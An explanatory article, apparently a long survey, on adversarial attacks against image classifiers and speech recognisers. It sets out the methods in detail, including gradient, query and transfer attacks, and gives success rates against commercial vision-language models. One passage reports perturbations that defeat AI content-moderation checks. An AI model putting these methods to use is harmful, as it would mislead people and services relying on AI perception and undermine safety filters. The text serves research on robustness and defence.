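# Adversarial fragility of computer vision, and how it compares with speech recognition

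## What does it mean to fool a vision or speech system?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still judge it correctly. The familiar examples are photographs. Hugh Zhang's 2018 article in The Gradient, *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, shows two pictures of a snail that look alike to a person, one of which a Google image-recognition network labelled a mitten. In an adversarial recording, listeners hear one sentence and a speech recogniser (a system that turns recorded speech into text) writes down another. Researchers made adversarial images first and for years found adversarial recordings harder to make, so people came to see machine vision as the easier target. Judging that view requires knowing something about what each kind of system computes.

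### Image classifiers

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore consists of 150,528 numbers. From these, an image classifier computes a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "snail", "mitten" and "toaster". It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Its answer is the label with the highest probability, even if the picture shows something that isn't on the list.

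A vision network turns pixels into scores through layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants, called weights. In a convolutional network, the standard design for many years, small blocks of weights slide across the picture and give a high value wherever the pixels beneath resemble their pattern. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the same method at the front of many speech recognisers, where the blocks slide only along time instead of across two dimensions.

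Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If the network assigns 0.9 to "snail" for a picture of a snail, the loss is about 0.1; if it assigns 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss would rise or fall if each quantity in the calculation changed slightly. Training computes the gradient for the weights, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across a large collection of labelled pictures.

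An attacker can run the same calculation for the pixels. Zhang notes that training changes the model and keeps the data fixed, while an attack does the opposite. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) add that the properties that make neural networks easy to train also make them easy to attack, because training and attacks rely on the same optimisation methods.

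### Speech recognisers

A speech recognizer receives audio as a long sequence of numbers. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used audio sampled 16,000 times a second, so a five-second sentence was 80,000 numbers. The output is text of any length, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with that length, so no network can compute a separate score for each sentence as an image classifier does for each label.

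The classic solution, which Abdullah and colleagues set out stage by stage, begins with signal processing. The program picks out the stretches that contain speech, filters off the high frequencies and cuts what remains into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long. It then summarises each frame as mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC), in four steps:

1. A discrete Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is within the frame.
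2. A mel filter rescales the result to imitate the ear's uneven sensitivity, giving more weight to the range of human speech.
3. A logarithm compresses the intensities, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity.
4. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the outcome as a sum of cosine components. The program keeps the components that carry most of the information and discards the others.

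Engineers designed all four steps, none of which is learned from training data. Image classifiers, by contrast, almost always work directly on raw pixels. In speech recognition, a perturbation, the change an attacker adds to the original input, has to survive these fixed steps to reach the network. An attacker who wants gradients for the sound samples also has to carry the calculation back through the steps. Carlini and Wagner did so for Mozilla's open version of DeepSpeech, a recogniser of this classic type.

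DeepSpeech processes 50 frames of audio a second. For each frame, its network outputs a probability for every letter, for the space and for a special "blank" symbol. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a running state from one frame to the next, so earlier sounds influence the probabilities for later ones. Because people do not speak at one letter per frame, the raw output contains repeated letters and blanks. For the word "lock", Abdullah and colleagues give "llo-ockk" as a typical output, where the dash is the blank.

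Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the training method behind DeepSpeech, doesn't require anyone to mark which frame belongs to which letter. It turns a string of frame labels into text by merging identical neighbours and then deleting the blanks. Many strings can produce the same text, and CTC defines the probability of a text as the sum of their probabilities. If a clip has only two frames, and in each the network gives 0.6 to "a", 0.3 to the blank and 0.1 to "b", then the strings "aa", "a-" and "-a" all produce the text "a", with probabilities of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.18. The text "a" therefore has a probability of 0.72, and its CTC loss, again the negative logarithm, is about 0.33. A real sentence has hundreds of frames and an enormous number of such strings, but reusing partial sums keeps the calculation manageable.

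To produce a transcript, the program still has to search for the most probable text. Greedy decoding takes the best symbol in each frame and applies the two rules. Beam search follows several candidate strings at once and compares their total probabilities, often using a dictionary. The two rules alone would turn "llo-ockk" into "loock", but a decoder that also uses a dictionary can still produce "lock". An image classifier doesn't need this search because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, the network directly outputs the probability of each label.

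Newer recognisers depart from this scheme in two directions. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) drops the hand-designed features. Seven convolutional blocks turn the raw waveform into a vector about every 20 milliseconds, and a Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, relates these vectors across the whole utterance. Most of the learning happens on recordings without transcripts. The training procedure masks about 49% of the time steps, and the model has to pick the true content of each masked step from a set that also holds 100 decoys from the same recording. Engineers then add an output layer for characters and tune the model with CTC on transcribed speech. After pretraining on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, ten minutes of transcribed speech were enough to bring errors on clean read English below one word in twenty. In one respect this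 design resembles an image classifier more than DeepSpeech does, because its learned layers start from the raw signal.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents Whisper, a model built at OpenAI and trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Whisper keeps a fixed front end, which converts each 25-millisecond window of sound into 80 logarithmic intensities on the mel scale, with a new window every 10 milliseconds. This is roughly the MFCC method without its last step. An encoder processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The decoder chooses each token based on the sound and the tokens already written, so it also acts as a language model. An attack on a CTC model changes the letters of individual frames, while an attack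 on Whisper has to influence a sequence of choices in which each wrong token becomes context for the next. This may help or hinder the attacker, depending on what they want the transcript to say.

### The attack, stated exactly

Write f for the model, x for the original input, y for the correct answer, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as a search through a set of allowed perturbations for the one that raises the loss most. With the limit they study, the problem reads:

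maximise L(f(x + δ), y), provided that no entry of δ is larger than ε in either direction.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, each pixel can change independently by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. For sound, the same formula applies to samples instead of pixels. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises L(f(x + δ), t) within the same budget. Some attacks instead fix the wrong answer and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it.

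An attack succeeds only if it changes the system's output, which a higher loss does not guarantee. If the probability of "snail" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss has risen but the label is still right. The formula also does not measure human judgment directly. Its budget limits how much the input can change, as a substitute for requiring that a person looking or listening would still judge the input correctly. Mądry and colleagues name better notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for research. The substitute is weaker for sound. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) observes that keeping the numerical changes small usually makes an altered picture indistinguishable from the original, but that an altered recording can stay within an equally strict limit and still be audibly different.

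### Goals and knowledge

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose. For a picture of a snail, an untargeted attack could produce "mitten", "toaster" or any other wrong label, while a targeted attack might have to produce "toaster". The two goals differ much more in speech. Carlini and Wagner remark that making a recogniser write "test sentense" for "test sentence" does little for an adversary, although it technically counts as a successful untargeted attack. The targeted attack in Olivier and Raj's *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) had to make Whisper write the exact words "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for recordings of something else. Because one wrong letter matters little in a transcript, whereas one wrong label is a complete failure for an image classifier, counting successful untargeted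 attacks would make speech recognition look far more fragile than it is in use, while requiring a whole chosen sentence biases the comparison in its favour.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can for Whisper, whose weights OpenAI released. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, as with a commercial service that returns only a transcript. A black-box attacker can exploit transfer, in which an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. The attacker builds the example on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then submits it to the target system.

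In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) tested whether adversarial examples transfer between speech recognisers. They used their own recogniser to alter recordings, then played them to an Android phone running Google Voice. One sentence began "Her bearing was graceful and animated". Google Voice transcribed the original recording almost correctly, but it transcribed the altered one as "Mary was grateful then admitted". The paper gives only a few such transcripts and no success rate, so it shows that transfer can happen but not how often.

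### Measuring the damage and the change

Damage to a classifier can be measured as the share of pictures it labels wrongly. Transcripts need a finer measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser inserted, left out or replaced, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "open the door" and the transcript is "hope in the adore now", two words are replaced and two inserted, so the rate is four errors over three spoken words, or 133%. Olivier and Raj measured rates above 100% in attacks on several Whisper models.

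Word error rate counts harmful and harmless mistakes alike. Zhang mentions an attack that turns "I'm taking a walk in Central Park" into "I am taking a walk in Central Park". Counted naively, that is one replacement and one insertion over seven words, or 29%, with no change in meaning. Radford and colleagues therefore standardise spelling and contractions before scoring, which lowered the measured rate by up to half on several datasets. Recognisers also make errors when there is no attacker. *Speech and Language Processing* gives rates from around 2023–24 of 1.4% on clean audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Word error rate is still the field's usual measure. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which covered 86 models from 26 organisations by March 2026, relies on it but acknowledges that a single metric is not enough.

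The size of the change needs a scale too. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the strength of the original with that of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 20 · (log₁₀‖x‖ − log₁₀‖δ‖),

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. A perturbation one tenth as strong as the speech gives 20 decibels, one hundredth gives 40, and higher always means a weaker perturbation. Olivier and Raj show how much depends on the shape of a perturbation as well as its strength. They added random noise as strong as the speech itself (0 decibels) to recordings, and a small English-only Whisper model reached a word error rate of 46%. A perturbation at 40 decibels, built from the model's gradients, pushed the same model to 54%.

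Carlini and Wagner use a different scale, which compares the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording. Their figures are negative because the perturbation is quieter. The average in their first experiment was −31 decibels, roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Flipping the sign does not convert a figure from one scale to the other, because peak loudness and total strength can differ.

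### Where the comparison came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for small perturbations that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and got it to label pictures of quite different things as ostriches. Random noise did far less harm than these perturbations. According to the summary of their findings in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), some altered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals to the eye, and the same picture often fooled networks with different architectures or training data. Much simpler classifiers were also vulnerable, which suggests the weakness is not peculiar to deep networks.

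In July 2017, the linguist Mark Liberman asked the same question about speech-to-text (STT) systems in the Language Log post *Do STT systems have "intriguing properties"?* He wanted two clips that sound the same to a person but that a modern recogniser transcribes differently, for example as "Happy birthday" and "Many dungheaps". He saw no reason in principle why this couldn't be done, but thought it would be harder than with images for technical reasons, and knew of nobody who had done it.

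Cisse and colleagues published their experiments the same month. In a test with about 100 listeners, people could tell only 54% of the altered clips from the originals (guessing would give 50%). But when the researchers tried to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, its output moved towards that sentence only if it sounded much like the original. They concluded that targeted attacks are much more challenging on speech than on vision systems that locate a person's joints or divide a street scene into regions. They were not comparing speech recognisers with image classifiers.

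Six months later, Carlini and Wagner provided the demonstration Liberman had asked for. Language Log's *Adversarial attacks on modern speech-to-text* presented one of their clips, which sounds like "without the dataset the article is useless" but was transcribed as "okay google browse to evil dot com". A commenter there noted that an attack on a picture can only produce a label the classifier already has, whereas this attack produced a whole sentence that had presumably never occurred in the training data.

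Qin and colleagues drew what was by 2019 the standard contrast between vision and speech. They wrote that adversarial images are imperceptible and still work when photographed, while adversarial speech is often audible and fails "over the air", when a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone records it. They set out to narrow both gaps. Their description fitted targeted attacks on neural speech recognisers, which were their concern. It fits the untargeted examples of Cisse and colleagues poorly, because listeners could hardly pick them out and a few worked through a phone's microphone. The image attacks in the comparison only had to swap one label for another. The remaining question is whether vision is still the easier target when the attacker's goal, knowledge, budget and physical route to the system are the same for both.

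## How are tiny changes that flip an image's label found?

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can find a damaging perturbation with a single gradient calculation, and a much better one by repeating it a few dozen times. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the classifier's outputs or take it from a similar model. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2014 and 2018, on classifiers that are now obsolete. By 2023, researchers had begun using the methods against commercial models that describe pictures in words.

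### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. As long as the changes are small, the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function of the pixel values:

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th value. Each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Making that choice for every value gives the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

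x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the list of gradients, and "sign" turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative one into −1. Values with large and small gradients therefore move equally far. The loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradients, ignoring their signs, which can be a lot because a picture has so many values. If the average gradient, ignoring signs, were 0.00002 per brightness level, moving all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture by one level would raise the loss by about 3. The probability of the right label would then fall from 0.9 to below 0.05.

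The method requires the weights and the correct label. In its first tests, in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 of 255 levels. A simple linear classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. This is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, another network got 87.15% wrong at a limit of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values. For one photograph, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time.

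Allowing larger changes does not help this method much. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels, for limits from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Some of those errors would have occurred without an attack. It makes sense that the error rate changes little, because the method measures the slopes only at the original picture, and they may be quite different 32 levels away.

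### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and measure the slopes again after each one. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used as their main attack, repeats the following update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y))).

Here α is the step size. After the step, the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the nearest allowed value.

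If a pixel starts at 100, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2, and its gradient stays positive, projected gradient descent moves it to 102, 104, 106 and then 108. Each further step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The fast gradient sign method moves the same pixel to 108 in one step. The two methods differ for pixels whose gradient changes sign along the way. If the gradient turned negative after the third step, projected gradient descent would move the pixel from 106 back to 104, while the fast gradient sign method would already have left it at 108.

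Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget instead of from the original picture. In the example, the pixel might start at 95 and would reach 108 on the seventh step. To check whether the starting point matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart but at almost the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

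The attacker needs the same knowledge as before and perhaps ten to a hundred times as much computation. Repeating the step helped little with untargeted attacks on old, undefended networks, which a single step could already fool, but it helped a great deal with targeted attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared single and repeated steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 classifier had labelled correctly. They picked wrong labels at random and searched for the smallest budget that would produce each one. A single step succeeded for 2% of the photographs, at any budget they tried. Repeated steps, without the random start, succeeded for 99%, with an average budget of about 2.5 brightness levels.

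Repeating the step also strengthens attacks on networks trained to resist them. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a limit of 8, its accuracy fell to 56.1% after one step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after twenty. Testing it with only the single-step attack would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

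### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Both methods above fix a budget and do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner fixed the wrong label t and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ₜ, −κ).

Z denotes the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. The first term is the size of the perturbation, as a sum of squares. The second is c times the gap between the highest score among the other labels and the target's score. If "snail" has the highest score, 9, and the target "toaster" scores 4, the second term is 5c. It shrinks as the "toaster" score catches up and reaches zero when the two are equal. With κ set to 0, only the size of the perturbation matters after that, so the search reduces it until the image is only just classified as "toaster". A larger κ makes the search continue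 until "toaster" leads by that margin. This requires a larger perturbation, but the resulting image is more likely to fool other networks too.

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the search stays at the original picture, and if it is too large, the search moves quickly to any perturbation that works, however big. To find a good value, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values for each picture, narrowing the range each time, and ran up to 10,000 gradient steps per value. Their use of raw scores instead of the usual cross-entropy is also related to c. On their digit classifier, cross-entropy was roughly half a million times steeper at the nearest adversarial example than at the original picture, so no single c could suit the whole search.

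The attack must also produce a valid image. It keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1 by setting it to ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusting w instead of the pixel itself. At the end, it rounds every value to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. When rounding made the attack fail, changing one value at a time fixed it in every case.

Carlini and Wagner also built one version that minimises the largest change to any value and another that minimises the number of changed pixels. In 2016, all three versions made Inception v3 give the chosen label on 100% of the pictures. The largest change averaged about 1.5 brightness levels when the target label was random, and only about 2.5 when it was the label the network rated least likely. In the extreme case, changing the lowest bit of each pixel was enough, a difference nobody could see. No picture took more than a few minutes. Attacks that use the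 weights of an undefended classifier therefore had hardly any room to improve ten years ago, and later work has concentrated on attackers with less information or tighter restrictions.

### One pattern for many pictures

All the perturbations so far fit one picture only. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that change the label of most pictures they are added to. Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern v and goes through a set of training pictures one at a time:

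1. If adding v already changes the label of the picture, it moves on to the next.
2. If not, it computes the smallest extra change Δv that pushes the picture over the boundary to another label.
3. It adds Δv to the pattern and trims the sum to the budget, so that v becomes Π(v + Δv).

The method repeats its pass through a set of images until a single pattern fools a large enough share of them. Finding the pattern requires a network's weights, but the attacker can then apply it to new images without calculating anything further or knowing in advance what they will be.

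Patterns that were built from 10,000 training pictures and altered brightness by at most 10 levels changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet pictures, depending on which of six networks of the time classified them. These figures include the few pictures whose label changed from one wrong answer to another. A pattern built from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still changed the label of more than 30% of new ones. The networks gave most of the altered pictures one of a handful of labels, which the algorithm had not chosen in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy especially large regions in the space of possible images.

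The patterns also worked on other networks, at rates between 39% and 74%, with the highest rates between networks of similar design. An attacker could therefore prepare a pattern without knowing the pictures or the target network's weights, and expect it to change the label of roughly half the pictures.

### A few pixels, or one

A sparse attack limits how many pixels may change, but not by how much. Carlini and Wagner's version first runs their ordinary attack on the whole picture, then finds the pixel that contributed least and permanently restores its original value. It repeats this until the attack no longer works. On Inception v3, it always succeeded, changing an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels to get any wrong label, 410 to get a randomly chosen one and 5,200 to get the least likely one. On images of digits, such changes were visible.

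*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes a way to find attacks that change only one pixel. Each candidate attack consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A method called differential evolution starts with 400 random candidates. In each round it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones and keeps a new one only if it does better than the candidate it would replace. It stops after at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 trials. The attacker needs the probabilities that the network assigns to its labels, but not the network's weights.

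Changing one pixel was enough to change the label of 22.6% to 35.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures, depending on the network, and of 16.04% of ImageNet pictures with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The higher figures sometimes quoted for this attack, 64% to 73%, come from a version of CIFAR-10 that already contained blurred, rotated and damaged pictures. A single altered pixel in a 32-by-32 picture is often easy to spot, so the attack is interesting mainly as evidence that many pictures lie close to a boundary between labels.

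### Estimating the gradient by queries

A commercial service doesn't publish its weights, but an attacker can submit pictures and read the answers. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, showed how to recover a usable gradient this way. They add n patterns of random noise, u₁ to uₙ, to the picture, ask for the probability F of the target label each time, and average:

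∇F(x) ≈ (1/σn) · Σ uᵢ · F(x + σuᵢ),

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The patterns come in pairs, one the negative of the other. If adding a pattern raises the probability of "toaster" from 0.30 to 0.32 and subtracting it lowers it to 0.28, the pattern gets a positive weight in the average. If both queries return the same probability, the pair cancels out. The attacker then carries out projected gradient descent with the estimate in place of the true gradient.

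They tested this on Inception v3, with random target labels and a limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. Two harder versions assume that the service reveals less:

- **Only the top label and its score.** The attack starts from a picture that really shows a toaster and moves it step by step towards the picture of the snail, making sure that "toaster" stays on top. It succeeded on 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries.
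- **Only the top label.** The attack adds random noise to the current picture many times and counts how often the target label survives. That share replaces the missing score. It succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial service. At that rate, a typical attack would cost about $28 if the service returned all its probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. They also made Google Cloud Vision, a paid image-labelling service, return a label of their choice. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that this took about 20,000 queries for one picture, with a perturbation limit of 25.5 levels, twice that of the laboratory tests.

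*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an even simpler search. It picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds it to the picture or subtracts it, and keeps the change if the service's confidence shifts toward a wrong label. The program takes fewer than 20 lines and also fooled Google Cloud Vision, but it needs confidence scores. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only the final label. It starts with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers, trying random steps and keeping those that bring the picture closer to the original while the classifier still gets it wrong. Because the starting picture is already misclassified, success is measured by how small the perturbation becomes. On standard tests of the time, the perturbations ended up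 about as small as those from gradient-based attacks.

### Borrowing the gradient from another model

Sending thousands of queries is slow and may attract attention. Attackers can avoid most or all of them through transfer, which means building adversarial examples on one model and using them against another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), researchers created artificial inputs, had the target service label them, and trained a surrogate model on the results. Adversarial examples built on the surrogate then fooled models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively. The researchers had trained these models on the companies' platforms under their own accounts, so the figures don't describe attacks on the companies' finished products.

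These were untargeted attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that on large ImageNet classifiers, too, untargeted examples transfer easily. Targeted ones usually fooled the second model as well, but almost never into giving the chosen label. The remedy was to attack several surrogates f₁ to fₘ at once:

minimise (1/m) · Σ L(fⱼ(x + δ), t), within the budget.

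A perturbation that produces the target label in every surrogate is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. With this method, a large proportion of targeted examples transferred for the first time. The altered pictures also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data the attackers did not know. Success rates still ranged from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Attacks on speech recognisers have transferred less readily.

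### Commercial models since 2025

Today the most widely used vision systems are vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which take a picture and a question and answer in sentences. They have no fixed list of labels, so a targeted attack tries to make the model describe an altered photograph of one scene as if it showed another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* without querying the target models while building the perturbation. They used three public versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives a picture and a fitting caption similar lists.

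Each step of the attack crops a random part of the altered picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. The program then computes how similar the crop's embedding is to that of a target picture, averages the result over the three CLIP models, and moves every pixel value by up to one level in the direction that raises the similarity. After 300 steps, faint shapes from the target picture appear near the centre. When Li and colleagues compared whole pictures instead of crops, the perturbation matched the target more closely on the CLIP models but mostly failed on the commercial models. Using one CLIP model instead of three cut success by about 40%.

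The table shows the share of 100 pictures for which the attack succeeded. The last column averages the results of a later attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, also on 100 pairs of pictures. That attack comes from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), where "MLLMs" are multimodal large language models.

| Limit per pixel value (of 255) | GPT-4o, 2025 | Gemini 2.0, 2025 | Claude 3.5, 2025 | Three newer models, 2026 |
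|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 4% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% | 60% |
| 32 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 80% |

These rates look as high as those of the old attacks on classifiers, but they allow larger changes to the picture and use a looser definition of success. Carlini and Wagner needed changes of one or two levels on a model whose weights they had, whereas a limit of 4 achieves little here. Li and colleagues also count an attack as a success when the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture score above 0.3 for similarity. When they instead required all of several keywords for the target picture, success at limit 16 fell to 13% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. An attack that must make a speech recogniser produce an exact sentence faces a test more like the keyword test than the similarity score.

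Changes within a limit of 16 are also sometimes visible. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) improves on the 2025 attack. Its participants thought that about 30% of the pictures from the old version and 32% from the new one had been altered.

Longer reasoning has not protected the models. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in text before answering, was as easy to fool as GPT-4o, with attacks succeeding 94% of the time. They suggest that the reasoning happens only in text, after the model has already misread the picture. OpenAI's o3 could zoom in on parts of a picture, and in one case it described an area as "glitchy", inspected it, and still gave an answer close to the attacker's target. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), setting GPT-5.5 to high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate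 from 64% to 70%. In content moderation, the same attack cut the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The perturbations can also survive ordinary handling of image files. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), 90% of 50 altered pictures still fooled GPT-5 after JPEG compression, and 96% did after resizing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that a screenshot of an altered picture misled reverse image search. Its perturbations, made using public CLIP models, also led Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking to state that a picture of a woman and its altered copy showed two different people.

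*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that plain transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, and that attackers need several surrogates and randomly varied inputs to compensate. Open models also differ widely. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on the small model Granite-Vision at larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. Even an attack that works very well with access to a model's weights may not transfer to other models. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) reports average success above 92% on the open models BLIP-2 and LLaVA for pictures whose effect depends on the question, but most standard techniques for improving transfer added little.

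*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports the clearest failure of transfer. The attack targeted a model's confidence instead of its answer. The paper scored how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Perturbations computed with the weights of Gemma 3 or LLaVA lowered that model's score by 0.44 to 0.76. On other models, the same pictures lowered the score by only 0.006 to 0.024 on average, and a universal pattern did no better than random noise of the same strength. Perturbations that carry recognisable features of another picture seem to transfer much better than those that exploit a detail of one model's calculations.

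Far more of this evidence comes from images than from sound. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of models that handle several kinds of input. Of these, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio, so vision may have a reputation as the easier target partly because more people attack it.

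## Which plainly visible changes also mislead vision systems?

The attacks described so far mostly rely on changes that people hardly notice. Vision systems also fail on obvious changes, such as a tilt, a blur or a handwritten note, and on some unaltered photographs.

Some of these failures happen by chance, and others turn up only when someone searches for them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call the first kind average-case and the second worst-case. Average-case robustness is the probability P(f(c(x)) = y) that a model f gives the right answer y for a random picture x after a corruption c, such as fog or blur, drawn at random with roughly its real-life frequency. Worst-case robustness is the probability that the answer stays right under every change an attacker may make. Suppose a classifier labels a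 picture correctly at 95 of 100 equally likely angles. Its average-case score for that picture is 95%, but its worst-case score is zero, because an attacker will choose one of the other five.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured both scores for rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's size. A limit on how much each pixel can change would rule out most of these, because even a slight rotation changes many pixels a lot. To find the worst case, they tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which made 775 per picture.

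Their ImageNet classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that researchers used as a standard for years. It labelled 76.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and 63.4% after one random rotation and shift. Accuracy fell to 47.8% when the attacker could pick the worst of ten random tries, and to 31.4% with a full search of all 775 combinations of rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10, a similar network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 60.9% after a random change and to 2.8% under the full search. Losing the corners of the picture does not explain the failures, because the full search still cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4% when the researchers added black borders that kept the whole picture in view.

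Gradients work well for finding pixel changes that fool a classifier, but they helped little in finding rotations and shifts. After 200 gradient steps on the angle and the shift, ImageNet accuracy was 63.1%, about the same as after one random try. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the steps tend to stop at a nearby local maximum that is lower than others. Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift worked better and didn't require access to the model's weights.

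Larger training sets have not removed the problem. *Lost in Translation* (2024) describes tests with shifts of a single pixel, which nobody would notice. One test checked whether a picture and its shifted copy retrieved the same nearest match from a collection. With DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled photographs, they did so less than 85% of the time, and for less than 63% of pictures when an adversary chose the shift. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Engstrom and colleagues, because retrieving the same match is a stricter requirement than keeping the same label.

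### Blur, noise and weather

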